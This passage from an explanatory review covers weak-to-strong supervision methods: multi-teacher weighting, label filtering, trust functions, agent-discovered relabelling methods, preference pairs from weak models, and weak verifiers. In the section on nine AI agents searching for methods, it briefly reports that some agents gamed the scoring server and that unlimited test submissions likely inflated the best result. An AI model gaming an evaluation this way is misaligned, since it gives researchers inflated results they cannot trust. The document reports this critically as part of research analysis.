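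This supports looking for teachers whose knowledge differs from the student's. But similarity varied mainly from task to task, so the result doesn't show how to choose among several teachers for one task. The paper also notes that correlation doesn't establish cause. Testing for cause would require making a teacher less similar to the student without making it less accurate, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

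Teachers that make different mistakes may also be getting harder to find. The researchers divided 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. On two broad collections of difficult questions, the more accurate models made mistakes that were more alike. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. If the trend has continued in newer models, adding teachers will provide less new information than their number suggests.

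### The part of an error that reaches the student

Teachers' mistakes can differ in ways that don't affect the student. In Li and Cai's analysis of linear students and squared error, a student inherits only the part of a teacher's error that it can represent, so each teacher's weight should depend only on that part.

For an invented example, suppose two teachers make uncorrelated mistakes and the student could represent the truth exactly. Teacher A has an error of 5, of which the student inherits 4. Teacher B has an error of 10, of which the student inherits only 1. When mistakes are uncorrelated, the best weights are proportional to one divided by the error. The choice of which error to use changes the result completely:

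| Weights based on | Weight on A | Weight on B | Error of combined teachers | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total error | 2/3 | 1/3 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Inherited error | 1/5 | 4/5 | 6.6 | 0.8 |

The second set of weights doubles the combined teachers' error but more than halves the student's. Li and Cai prove that the ratio between the student's avoidable errors under the two kinds of weighting can be arbitrarily large. Knowing each teacher's total error and exactly how the errors correlate isn't generally enough to work out the student's error, because the same totals can be split in many ways between errors the student inherits and errors it filters out.

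A teacher's accuracy still helps predict its value to the student when its errors have no special structure. In simulations, the correlation between accuracy and value was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions, and 0.34 when they were structured. Li and Cai constructed these errors themselves, and leave open how often real teachers make structured errors.

### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

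The inherited error depends on the truth, so estimating it requires some information about the truth. Li and Cai show with a small example that teachers' answers may not provide this, however many there are. Each example has three features, u, z and v, which are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can use u and z but not v. The teachers' answers are

- teacher 1: 2u + z + v
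- teacher 2: −2u + z − v.

In the first world, the correct answer is ½u + v. In the second, it is −½u − v.

If teacher 1 gets weight w and teacher 2 gets 1 − w, the student learns (4w − 2)u + z. The best w makes the coefficient of u match the truth, so w should be 5/8 in the first world and 3/8 in the second.

| Weight on teacher 1 | Student's error in the first world | Student's error in the second world |
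|---|---|---|
| 5/8 | 2 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 3/8 | 3 | 2 |

The inputs, the teachers' answers and every student trained on them are identical in the two worlds. No method that uses only these can determine which weights to use, and equal weights are the safest choice. Assuming most teachers are better than chance doesn't help, because in each world one teacher's answers tend to rise as the true answer rises, while the other's tend to fall.

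The same data also can't determine whether to train a student at all. In the first world, a student trained only on teacher 1's answers does worse than the teacher, with an error of 4.25 against 3.25. In the second, the student does better, with an error of 8.25 against 11.25. The student disagrees with teacher 1 by the same amount in both worlds, so an experimenter who measured only that disagreement could not tell which world they were in.

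### How many clean labels settle the choice

If these two worlds are the only possibilities, one noiseless label is enough to tell them apart. For instance, when u and v are both +1, the correct answer is 1.5 in the first world and −1.5 in the second.

Usually the coefficient of u could be anything, so the experimenter has to estimate it by multiplying each clean label by u and averaging the results. This estimate approaches ½ in the first world and −½ in the second. With n noise-free labels, choosing w from this estimate adds an average of 1/n to the lowest possible error. Equal weights add 0.25, so the estimate is better on average with five or more labels. With 100 labels, it adds 0.01.

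Weighting m teachers requires estimating at most m − 1 numbers. The added error grows roughly in proportion to (m − 1)/n, where n is the number of clean labels, however many features the student has. Choosing weights can therefore take far fewer clean labels than training the student from scratch. Weak teachers are most useful when clean labels are scarce compared with what the student has to learn, and when some mixture of the teachers is close to the truth. With enough clean labels, training on them directly is better than only choosing weights.

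More assumptions can further reduce the number of clean labels needed. If the experimenter knows exactly how the teachers were trained, the teachers' answers may determine some of the missing numbers. With at least three teachers, a version of conditional independence adapted to the student leaves only one number to estimate. Unlabelled data can't confirm either assumption. The clean labels also have to include the cases the choice depends on. If the teachers differ mainly on a kind of example that makes up 1% of the data, 100 randomly chosen labels will include none of those examples about 37% of the time.

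Li and Cai's results come from a recent preprint with only synthetic experiments. The results assume that every teacher's labels go through the same linear training procedure with the same settings, so they don't cover ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model. In the linear case, training one student on a weighted mixture of labels gives the same result as training one student per teacher and mixing the students' answers with the same weights. An experimenter can therefore train the students separately and use clean labels to choose the weights.

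For language models, mixing the students is no longer equivalent to mixing the labels, but testing one student per teacher is still a sensible way to choose among teachers. On CosmosQA, it would have revealed the 5-point difference between the students of GPT2-Large and OPT, even though the two teachers were equally accurate. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take several hundred clean labels, many more than the linear example suggests.

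## Filtering and correcting a weak teacher's labels

Even a single teacher's labels vary in reliability. A program that can estimate which labels are likely to be wrong can discard them, give them less weight in the loss, or replace them with better estimates.

### Discarding, weighting and replacing

Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 emails as spam or genuine and gets 700 right. A scoring program then sorts the labels into a top half that is 90% accurate and a bottom half that is 50% accurate. If the mistakes are random, a label with error rate η is worth roughly (1 − 2η)² of a clean label. If all 1,000 labels are treated alike, they are worth 1,000 × 0.4² = 160 clean ones. The top half alone is worth 500 × 0.8² = 320, so discarding the bottom half doubles the value of the data.

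How to treat doubtful labels depends on their accuracy. Two-class labels that are 50% accurate contain no information, so discarding them loses nothing. If the bottom half were 60% accurate, it would be as useful as another 20 clean labels, so the program should keep it at a low weight. If it were only 30% accurate, reversing every label would make it as useful as 80 clean ones. With more than two classes, knowing that a label is wrong doesn't identify the right one, so the program needs another source of answers, usually the student.

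Discarding labels also changes the mix of examples the student sees. If easy emails tend to score higher, the student is left with few hard ones, even if all the remaining labels are correct.

### Replacements that repeat the mistake

A student that has already trained on weak labels may have learned the mistakes it is supposed to correct. Fan and Li (2026), in *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, measured this on CIFAR-100N, a set of 100 classes of photographs in which people mislabeled 40.2% of the images. Among the images whose labels looked most reliable, the network's proposed replacement matched the existing label 99.7% of the time but was correct only 74.7% of the time.

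Many correction methods use a single reliability score to set the weights of both the original label and the network's replacement for it. If a label looks 20% reliable, the student trains on a mixture of 20% label and 80% replacement, however doubtful the replacement is. Fan and Li's method, TRACE, scores the two separately. If the label scores 0.2 and the replacement 0.3, the label gets a weight of 0.2 and the replacement gets (1 − 0.2) × 0.3 = 0.24. The student then trains on a mixture of 45% label and 55% replacement, and the whole example gets a weight of 0.44 instead of 1.

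Adding TRACE to existing methods raised their accuracy by an average of 0.5 to 1.2 points. The gains may be small partly because TRACE scores a replacement by the network's own confidence, so it can't detect a mistake the network is confident about.

### Trust functions

A teacher's internal activations may show that an answer is doubtful even when the answer itself looks confident. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, used these activations to filter labels:

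1. The teacher answers questions whose correct answers are known.
2. For each answer, the program records the teacher's last-layer activations at the final token.
3. A small network, the trust function, learns to predict from these activations whether the answer is right.
4. The teacher labels new questions, and the trust function scores each label.
5. The student trains only on the labels with the highest scores.

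The table shows selected results as percentages of correct answers. The general-knowledge figures are averages over five multiple-choice tests. Within each row, the students in the last three columns trained on the same number of examples.

| Task | Teacher (accuracy) | Student | Before training | Unfiltered weak labels | Most trusted weak labels | Clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo2-1B (43.1) | OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
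| General knowledge | Qwen3-0.6B (52.6) | Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| AIME competition maths | Qwen3-1.7B (4.3) | Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| MATH problems | Gemma3-1B (43.5) | Llama-3.1-8B | 45.8 | 43.0 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2-1B (28.5) | OLMo2-13B | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B (6.9) | Qwen3-14B | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

Filtering made the clearest difference for Llama, which got worse when trained on unfiltered labels and better when trained on the 500 most trusted ones. The weakest results were in chess with OLMo2, where the 13-billion-parameter student recovered only half of the gap between its teacher and the ceiling, by the usual definition of PGR.

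Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe their results as "near-lossless", meaning that trusted weak labels work about as well as clean ones. In their 21 significance tests, clean labels were significantly better in seven, trusted weak labels in five, and the difference was not significant in nine. The student with clean labels scored higher in all five maths comparisons, though only two of those differences were significant.

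They measure the student's improvement over its own score before training, as a share of the improvement it gets from training on clean labels. This is a harder test than PGR when the student is already far ahead of its teacher. With unfiltered labels, Qwen3-14B reached a PGR of 0.97 on general knowledge but only 87% of the improvement it got from clean labels.

A much simpler filter worked nearly as well as the trust function for some students. The researchers gave the teacher five demonstrations in its prompt and kept the labels it was most confident about. On general knowledge, all five Qwen3 students scored within 0.6 points of their results with the trust function, but OLMo2-13B scored 3.0 points lower.

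#### Why weak labels sometimes beat clean ones

Qwen3-14B learned chess better from trusted weak labels than from clean ones mainly because of which puzzles the filter selected. The student scored 44.1% when trained on the teacher's moves for those puzzles, and 43.6% when trained on the dataset's answers to the same puzzles. With clean labels on other puzzles, it scored 39.9%. About 95% of the teacher's selected moves matched the dataset's answers, and the chess program Stockfish often rated the others as stronger than the dataset's.

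The trust function favoured easier puzzles, but that doesn't explain the large student's gain. Training it on unfiltered labels for puzzles of the same difficulty gave only 35.9%. But for the 1.7-billion-parameter student, matching the difficulty alone produced most of the improvement.

### The clean labels a trust function needs

In the chess experiments, the trust function improved as it was trained on more clean labels. Its AUC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct label above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.76 with 100 clean labels, 0.84 with 1,000, 0.89 with 10,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. But the ceiling student also trained on 50,000 clean labels, so anyone with that many could train the student on them directly.

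The method is more useful if a trust function trained on a task with plenty of clean labels also works on a task with none. A function trained on MATH problems had an AUC of 0.83 on Omni-MATH, a harder collection, although only 69% of the answers it selected were correct. One trained on chess had an AUC of just 0.56 on multiple-choice questions.

The general-knowledge result is probably inflated. A trust function trained on about 100,000 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, had an average AUC of 0.92 on five other tests. With the Qwen3 teacher, it was almost perfect on OpenBookQA and the two ARC tests, but scored 0.85 on SciQ and 0.76 on SocialIQA. MMLU's auxiliary training set also has about 100,000 questions and includes some from ARC and OpenBookQA, so the trust function had probably seen some of the same questions with their correct answers. The SciQ and SocialIQA scores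 are a better guide to how it would do on new questions.

Deciding how many labels to keep also requires clean labels. For general knowledge, the researchers kept as many labels as the teacher had got right, up to 2,000, and they needed the true answers to count the correct ones. They also tried a more practical method on chess, using 3,000 clean labels to find a cut-off score that should keep the error rate below 10%. This cut-off kept 16% of the puzzles and met the target on new data. However, the formal guarantee applies only to a single cut-off chosen in advance. After correction for the 3,000 cut-offs they tried, the lowest error rate the method could guarantee was about 15%.

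### Nine AI agents search for better methods

Trust functions need clean labels to learn when a teacher is wrong, but Wen and colleagues looked for methods that work without them. They used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and trained Qwen3-4B-Base, the student, to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. The test data included comparisons from two collections not used in training.

Two of the researchers had tried four existing methods by hand, and the best reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The four methods were training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, training without a teacher, and training the student to write critiques that help the teacher.

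Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings and code. They had no access to the true labels, but they could submit predictions to a server that returned the PGR. Each agent got a different, deliberately vague starting direction, and the best PGR was 0.97. In a separate run without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, and their best PGR was a little under three times the human result, according to Anthropic.

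The table shows five of the methods that the agents found.

| Method | What it does with the weak labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Epiplexity | Replaces them with predictions from students trained on other examples, and makes these less confident where the student learned little | 0.62 |
| MDL curriculum | Trains on the teacher's most confident half first, then on everything with smaller updates | 0.68 |
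| Overlap density | Discards half of them | 0.75 |
| EM posterior | Replaces them with estimates that combine the teacher's label and the student's opinion | 0.78 |
| CCS with evolution strategy | Weights them by agreement with a probe of the student's activations, then continues training without them | 0.93 |

Discarding, weighting and replacing labels all worked far better than the methods the researchers had tuned by hand. The replacement method succeeded partly because its final stage rewards the student, without needing a teacher, for giving confident answers that stay the same when the two responses swap places.

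#### Overlap density

The name comes from Shin, Cooper and Sala's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024). They divide the signs of a correct answer into easy ones, which both models can use, and hard ones, which only the student can use. Suppose a teacher recognises spam only by requests for passwords, while the student could also learn to spot forged sender addresses. When an email has both signs, the teacher labels it correctly because of the password request, and the student can learn from that label that forged addresses also indicate spam. The student can then catch spam with a forged address but no password request, which the teacher would miss.

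In this theory, the student can learn the hard sign only from emails that contain both an easy sign and a hard one. Overlap density is the share of such emails. To find such examples, Shin and colleagues first treat those the teacher is unsure about as containing only hard signs. They then look for the remaining examples that most resemble the unsure ones.

The agents' method has the same name but works differently. It scores each weak label on four questions:

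- Can a simple classifier predict the label from the student's internal representation of the example?
- Do similar examples have the same label?
- Are there many similar examples?
- Is the teacher moderately confident, at around 89%?

The student then trains on the highest-scoring half, with equal numbers of each answer. The first two questions test whether a label fits the way the student already groups examples, so the method should remove isolated mistakes. But it could easily keep systematic ones, such as the same wrong label on every spam email that mentions an invoice.

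#### The EM posterior

This method estimates how the teacher errs and combines that with the student's opinion:

1. Before any training, the student says which response is better, using several prompts and both orders of the responses. Its average answer becomes the prior, the probability it gives each response before the teacher's label is taken into account.
2. The program estimates how often the teacher is right on different kinds of example. It uses the teacher's confidence, the student's average opinion, how much that opinion varies between prompts, and whether the two models agree.
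3. It combines the prior with the teacher's label to get a new probability, called the posterior.
4. The student trains on the posteriors. The program then repeats the estimates with the trained student's predictions, for two rounds in all.

Suppose the student gives response A a probability of 80%, but the teacher prefers B. If the teacher is right 70% of the time on such examples, the odds of A against B are 0.8 × 0.3 to 0.2 × 0.7, which gives A a probability of 63%. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, A's probability falls to 31%. If the teacher is guessing at random, it stays at 80%. Burns and colleagues' confidence loss also mixes the two models' answers, but it gives the student's answer the same weight on every example.

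The calculation is much like Dawid and Skene's label model, with the student as a second source. It starts from the student's prediction for each example instead of from how common each answer is, as theirs does. The teacher's error rates can also vary between examples.

With only two sources, the rate at which they agree isn't enough to determine how accurate each one is. If teacher and student agree on 62% of examples and err independently, their accuracies could be 70% and 80%, or 65% and 90%. The EM posterior gets around this by initially treating the student's stated probabilities as accurate. If the student is confidently wrong about some kind of response, the program will tend to attribute the disagreement to teacher error and change labels that were right. Using several prompts with the student doesn't provide a third independent source, because the same model answers each time.

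### Trials on other tasks and a larger model

Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on judging whether maths solutions and computer programs were correct, allowing changes only to their settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, about double the best hand-tuned result on code. The second reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the untrained student's predictions, which were much less accurate for code.

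They also tried the EM posterior on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score on held-out preference data rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The untrained model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. If a student gives response A a 52% probability of being better and a teacher that is right 70% of the time prefers response B, the posterior for A is 32%, close to the 30% implied by the teacher's label alone. The researchers had asked the model for only a one-letter answer, and they suspect that letting it reason first would produce stronger preferences.

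Anthropic's summary says this trial used the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats the claim. But the EM posterior had a PGR of 0.78, so the method that reached 0.97 may never have had a production trial.

The 0.97 is probably also too high, because the agents could submit predictions for the test data as often as they liked and keep whatever scored best. If 100 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best would score about 0.075 above its true level. Some agents also gamed the scoring. But a chance gain of around 0.075 can't explain the rise from 0.23, and the maths result suggests much of the improvement was real.

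### Can a relabelling student reach its ceiling?

The EM posterior adjusts each label, but a student can also rewrite the teacher's answers completely. *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) argues for this approach, called label refinement. The student reads some of the teacher's answers as examples in its prompt, writes its own answers to the training questions, and trains on those.

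In one experiment, weak models taught stronger ones to talk like a pirate. One teacher, Falcon-7B, named the wrong actor when asked who played Billy the Kid in a film. GPT-3.5, after reading other pirate-style answers, kept the style and named the right one. With Llama-2-7B as the teacher, GPT-4o-mini scored 7.3 out of 10 for content and 8.0 for style on a set of factual questions when refinement was used. With bootstrapping through GPT-3.5, it scored 3.8 and 8.4, learning the style but losing accuracy. With an approximation of the confidence loss, it scored 7.9 and 2.4, staying accurate but learning little of the style.

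The theory treats the student as a mixture of ways of answering, including the desired one. The teacher's examples only have to show which one that is, so errors in their content matter less. Suppose the student initially assigns a 10% probability to the desired way, answering as a pirate, and each example doubles the odds. After ten examples, the probability is 99.1%. Somerstep and colleagues prove that, in a simplified linear model, the error from choosing the wrong way of answering shrinks exponentially as the prompt gets longer. Training directly on the teacher's answers leaves the student between its old behaviour and the teacher's, and adding more answers doesn't remove the resulting error.

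However, a later paper with several of the same authors, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025), proves that refinement also leaves an error that more training questions can't remove. In the pirate example, 0.9% of the rewritten answers would still be in the ordinary style, whether the student rewrote a thousand answers or a million.

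The two results are compatible. The first applies as the prompt grows without limit, and it assumes that the teacher's answers resemble the desired style and no other. If the teacher imitated a pirate so badly that each example halved the odds of the student choosing the pirate style instead of doubling them, a longer prompt would make that choice less likely.

The later paper also describes an idealised procedure that avoids the remaining error. It separates the student's answers into groups, finds the group closest to the teacher's answers, and trains the student only on that group, so the teacher's answers are used only to choose among the student's own. This works if the program can tell the groups apart and the teacher's answers of each kind are closest to the student's answers of the same kind. In a small test with GPT-4o-mini, the procedure taught the persona without reducing accuracy,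 while refinement taught it only partly. The researchers warn that the procedure may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning, where correct and incorrect ways of answering are probably much harder to separate than writing styles.

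## Learning from a weaker model's worked solutions, comparisons and scores

A teacher that often gets the final answer wrong may still get most of the steps right. Suppose a small model solves maths problems in ten steps and gets each step right 95% of the time. Only about 60% of its solutions (0.95¹⁰) will have all ten steps right. A student trained only on the final answers therefore learns from labels that are about 60% accurate, while one trained on the full solutions learns from steps that are 95% accurate. A teacher may also be able to pick the better of two answers, or score an answer, without being able to write a good one itself.

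With all of these kinds of guidance, it matters whether anyone checked the teacher's work against known answers. If a program keeps only the correct answers, even a teacher that guesses at random will always appear to be right. The student is then also learning from the answer key, which is a very strong source of guidance.

### Reasoning copied from much smaller models

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, trained large models on step-by-step solutions written by small ones. The teachers were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters that had already learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning on maths problems. Each teacher wrote one solution to every problem in a set taken from the harder levels of MATH. The students were models with 7 to 32 billion parameters without this reinforcement learning. The researchers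 fine-tuned the students either on all of a teacher's solutions or only on those with the correct final answer.

The table gives average percentage accuracy on five maths and science tests, as reported in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*. The last column shows students that were themselves trained with reinforcement learning, whose accuracy the researchers treat as the upper limit.

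| Student | Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student before training | All solutions | Correct solutions only | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B (maths) | 0.5B | 21.3 | 30.7 | 31.8 | 41.7 | 49.3 |
| 7B (maths) | 1.5B | 30.9 | 30.7 | 45.6 | 50.8 | 49.3 |
| 14B | 1.5B | 30.9 | 35.9 | 42.6 | 47.1 | 54.7 |
| 14B | 7B | 50.5 | 35.9 | 49.9 | 53.2 | 54.7 |
| 32B | 1.5B | 30.9 | 38.9 | 45.4 | 50.9 | 59.6 |
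| 32B | 7B | 50.5 | 38.9 | 56.4 | 58.4 | 59.6 |
| 32B | 14B | 54.7 | 38.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 59.6 |

Unfiltered solutions raised the student's average in every pairing, and the student beat its teacher in all but one. The paper's headline figure is that weak teachers recovered close to 94% of the gains from reinforcement learning. That figure comes from one pair of models on one test, and it is less relevant to weak guidance because it relied on an answer key to remove the wrong solutions. Without the key, the same student recovered 58%.

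The paper also averages these percentages across tests, which gives 108% for the 7-billion-parameter student taught by the 1.5-billion-parameter model without filtering. That average includes 240% from a test on which the teacher scored only 2.5 points below the ceiling. Averaging the scores before calculating the percentage gives 80%.

Part of the improvement probably came from learning how to present an answer. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 14.1% on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing would give 25%. Training on unfiltered solutions from the smallest teacher raised this to 28.8%. It also raised the student's score on Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and maths questions, from 13.6% to 26.8%. The teacher itself scored only 9.9% on Minerva, so it is unlikely to have taught the student undergraduate science. The student's accuracy fell from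 60.2% to 52.0% on MATH, where it had been much better than this teacher before training.

#### Solutions with wrong answers

Yuan and colleagues also trained students only on solutions with wrong final answers. The 7-billion-parameter student, taught by the 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged 43.8%, up from 30.7% before training and slightly below the 45.6% it reached with all the solutions. Yuan and colleagues write that this student did better with only the wrong solutions than with all of them, but their table shows the opposite. The 14-billion-parameter student scored about the same with either set, and the largest student scored 2.8 points lower with only the wrong solutions.

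One of the paper's examples shows how a wrong solution can contain mostly good reasoning. The problem is to find the last digit of the number of ways to build certain chains of sets. The teacher correctly reduced it to the sum 2¹⁰ + 3¹⁰ + … + 11¹⁰, but then wrote that 5¹⁰ ends in 0 instead of 5. The trained student set the problem up the same way and got the arithmetic right.

A teacher's accuracy was again a poor guide to how well its student would do. On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter student reached 71.2% when taught by the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and 67.2% when taught by a 32-billion-parameter model without reinforcement learning. The larger teacher was more accurate on AMC, a school maths competition (42.5% against 27.5%), but the smaller one produced the better student there too. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a teacher's ability to reason explicitly matters more than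 its size or accuracy. But the small teacher had learned that ability from rewards for correct answers, so even its unfiltered solutions depended partly on clean labels.

### More solutions from a cheaper model

A weak model is usually cheaper to run, so the same budget buys more attempts. Suppose a small model solves a problem on 20% of its attempts, while a large one solves it on 40% but costs three times as much per attempt. Three attempts by the small model include at least one correct solution 49% of the time, compared with 40% for one attempt by the large model.

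Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, compared training data generated by Gemma2 models of 9 and 27 billion parameters. For each MATH problem, they collected 30 solutions from the small model or 10 from the large one, and discarded those with wrong final answers. The small model solved 6% more of the problems and produced 125% more distinct correct solutions per problem, but more of its remaining solutions reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Even so, training the large model on the small model's solutions gave 4.3% higher accuracy, in relative terms, than training it on its own solutions, and did not make its reasoning faulty more often.

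This advantage depends on the small model producing more solutions, and the extra solutions help mainly if something removes the wrong ones. When the researchers took one solution per problem from each model, the small model's solutions were the worse training data. They also repeated the experiment without the answer key, which left more than 65% of each model's solutions wrong and made the large model's solutions slightly better to train on. Asking a language model to judge the solutions reduced the share of wrong ones to about 25%, but the large model's solutions were still slightly better.

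Solutions from the cheaper of Google's Gemini 1.5 models were better to train on than those from the more expensive one, even without an answer key. However, the students were Gemma models learning from stronger teachers, so this was ordinary distillation. Without any checking, two of the three students learned better from five of the cheaper model's solutions per problem than from 35, probably because the larger set contained more wrong solutions.

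### Preferences between two weak answers

A comparison can be useful even if neither answer is worth copying. Suppose a student writes essays that deserve 7 out of 10, and the teachers' essays deserve 5 and 3. Copying the better essay would make the student worse. But the differences between the two essays may show what makes an essay better, and the student can improve its own essays in the same ways. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

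In their first experiment, quality meant the number of bold section headings in a response. The student, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, averaged 5.9 headings. Training it to copy responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, but training it to prefer three headings over two raised the average to 81.1. Reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged. The student evidently learned from the comparisons whether to use more or fewer headings. It did not learn when to stop, and when trained to prefer more, it began to turn nearly every word into a heading.

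Geng and colleagues then applied the method to Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, they collected one response from a small model and one from an even smaller model in the same family, and labelled the larger model's response as better without checking whether it was. The table shows average scores over 11 tests. The student averaged 57.2 before this training.

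| Source of preferred responses | Source of rejected responses | Score of the preferred model | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Stronger models, ranked by GPT-4o | Stronger models, ranked by GPT-4o | – | 63.0 |

The best weak pair matched a dataset that had cost about $10,000 to rank with GPT-4o. But Qwen2.5-3B scored twice as high as the student on MATH (63.1 against 31.2), so it wasn't weak at everything. The third row is better evidence that a student can learn from weak answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored below the student on nine of the 11 tests, and the student still improved on eight of those nine.

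The rule that the larger model's response is better worked well. It agreed with GPT-4o's judgement on 80.5% of pairs, and when the researchers relabelled the best dataset with GPT-4o's judgements, the student scored 62.9 instead of 63.4. But the rule relies on outside knowledge, so with human experts or unfamiliar models, someone would need another way to decide which source is usually better.

Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models, and not every pair helped. Larger quality gaps within a pair generally produced better students, but the benefit levelled off once the gap reached about half a point on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Training the student to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's responses over those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the student worse than before. In those cases, the student became less likely to produce either response. The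 researchers suspect that this is particularly harmful when both responses are much better than the student's own, because the student then learns to avoid good answers.

#### When subtracting one teacher from another works

Geng and colleagues also analyse a simple linear classifier, which we can picture as an arrow. Its accuracy depends on the angle between its arrow and the correct one, which is 36 degrees for 80% accuracy, 54 for 70% and 72 for 60%. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels over the worse teacher's moves its arrow in the direction from the worse teacher's arrow to the better one's. The better teacher's arrow is closer to the correct one, so this direction is partly towards the correct arrow, even if both teachers are worse than the student. The researchers prove that when the classifiers have more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly chosen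 pairs of teachers with accuracies of 70% and 60% can improve a student that is 80% accurate.

The guaranteed improvement can be very small, though. The table shows the highest accuracy the student can reach in this geometry, assuming ideal training that stops at the best moment and teachers whose mistakes are unrelated to the student's.

| Training | Student's best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Copying the 70% teacher | 81.8% |
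| Preferring the 70% teacher to the 60% one, with unrelated mistakes | 80.2% |
| Preferring the 70% teacher to the 60% one, with mistakes in the same direction | 87.4% |

If the teachers' mistakes are unrelated, the comparison is less useful than briefly copying the better teacher. When the teachers share their mistakes, which would ruin a majority vote, the comparison becomes much more useful because the subtraction cancels most of those mistakes. Two models from the same family probably share many mistakes, which may be why comparisons improved language models that copying made worse. None of the experiments isolates this effect.

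### Weighting many weak verifiers

Checking an answer can be easier than producing it. A verifier is a model or program that scores a proposed answer, and a weak one often accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined many of them using the same kind of label model that data programming uses for hand-written rules. Their system, Weaver, works as follows:

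1. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, writes 100 answers to each question.
2. Up to 33 verifiers score every answer. Some are reward models, and others are language models prompted to act as judges.
3. Weaver turns the scores into yes-or-no votes and drops verifiers that seem uninformative.
4. A label model estimates how reliable each remaining verifier is, assuming conditional independence.
5. Weaver selects the answer with the highest estimated probability of being correct.

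The label model also needs an estimate of how common correct answers are. The researchers get this from a labelled 1% of the questions, about 5 to 10 per test. The table shows accuracy in per cent on two of the four tests and the average over all four.

| How the final answer is chosen | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0 | 42.9 | 68.4 |
| Most common answer | 83.0 | 47.4 | 72.2 |
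| Highest unweighted average score from ten reward models | 75.4 | 41.3 | 69.1 |
| Weaver | 93.4 | 72.1 | 87.7 |
| Perfect verifier | 98.6 | 81.0 | 91.9 |

Weaver came within 4.2 points of a perfect verifier, which selects a correct answer whenever at least one of the 100 is correct. Its lead of 18.6 points over unweighted scoring overstates the benefit of the weights, because the unweighted method used only ten reward models. When both methods used the same verifiers, Weaver led by 2.4 to 10.1 points. That is still much more than label models usually gain over majority vote on text classification, probably because these verifiers' success rates differ by up to 37.5 points.

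The labelled set was too small to learn the weights from directly. When the researchers fitted weighted combinations to 1% of the labels rather than all of them, accuracy fell by an average of 20.1%. They also grouped questions by their ratio of correct to incorrect answers and fitted a separate label model to each group. Calculating that ratio requires knowing which answers are correct, so any result that uses these groups depends on more than the 1% of clean labels.

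Adding verifiers brought smaller and smaller improvements. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute this to biases that the verifiers share on hard questions. For example, reward models often favour longer answers, and a label model that assumes conditional independence will count that preference several times.

Weaver selects answers without changing the model that wrote them, so it doesn't show that a student can learn from the combined scores. The researchers did train a small, 400-million-parameter verifier to predict those scores. It needed 99.97% less computation to check answers and kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy, so it did not outperform the combination it learned from. For future work, the researchers suggest using the scores to train the model that writes the answers.

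### Rewards that are sometimes wrong

Reinforcement learning uses a verifier's scores for training. The student writes several answers to a question, the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Suppose the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones. A right answer then earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one 0.1. In general, the difference is

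1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected).

Training favours right answers on average as long as the verifier accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. If it accepts 50% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, the difference is −0.1, and training favours wrong answers. The same kind of threshold applies to a teacher who flips labels at random.

Rewards are noisier on hard questions. If the student answers correctly only 2% of the time, the first verifier gives one-eighth of its rewards to right answers. A right answer is still seven times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one, but the student needs many attempts before this difference outweighs chance.

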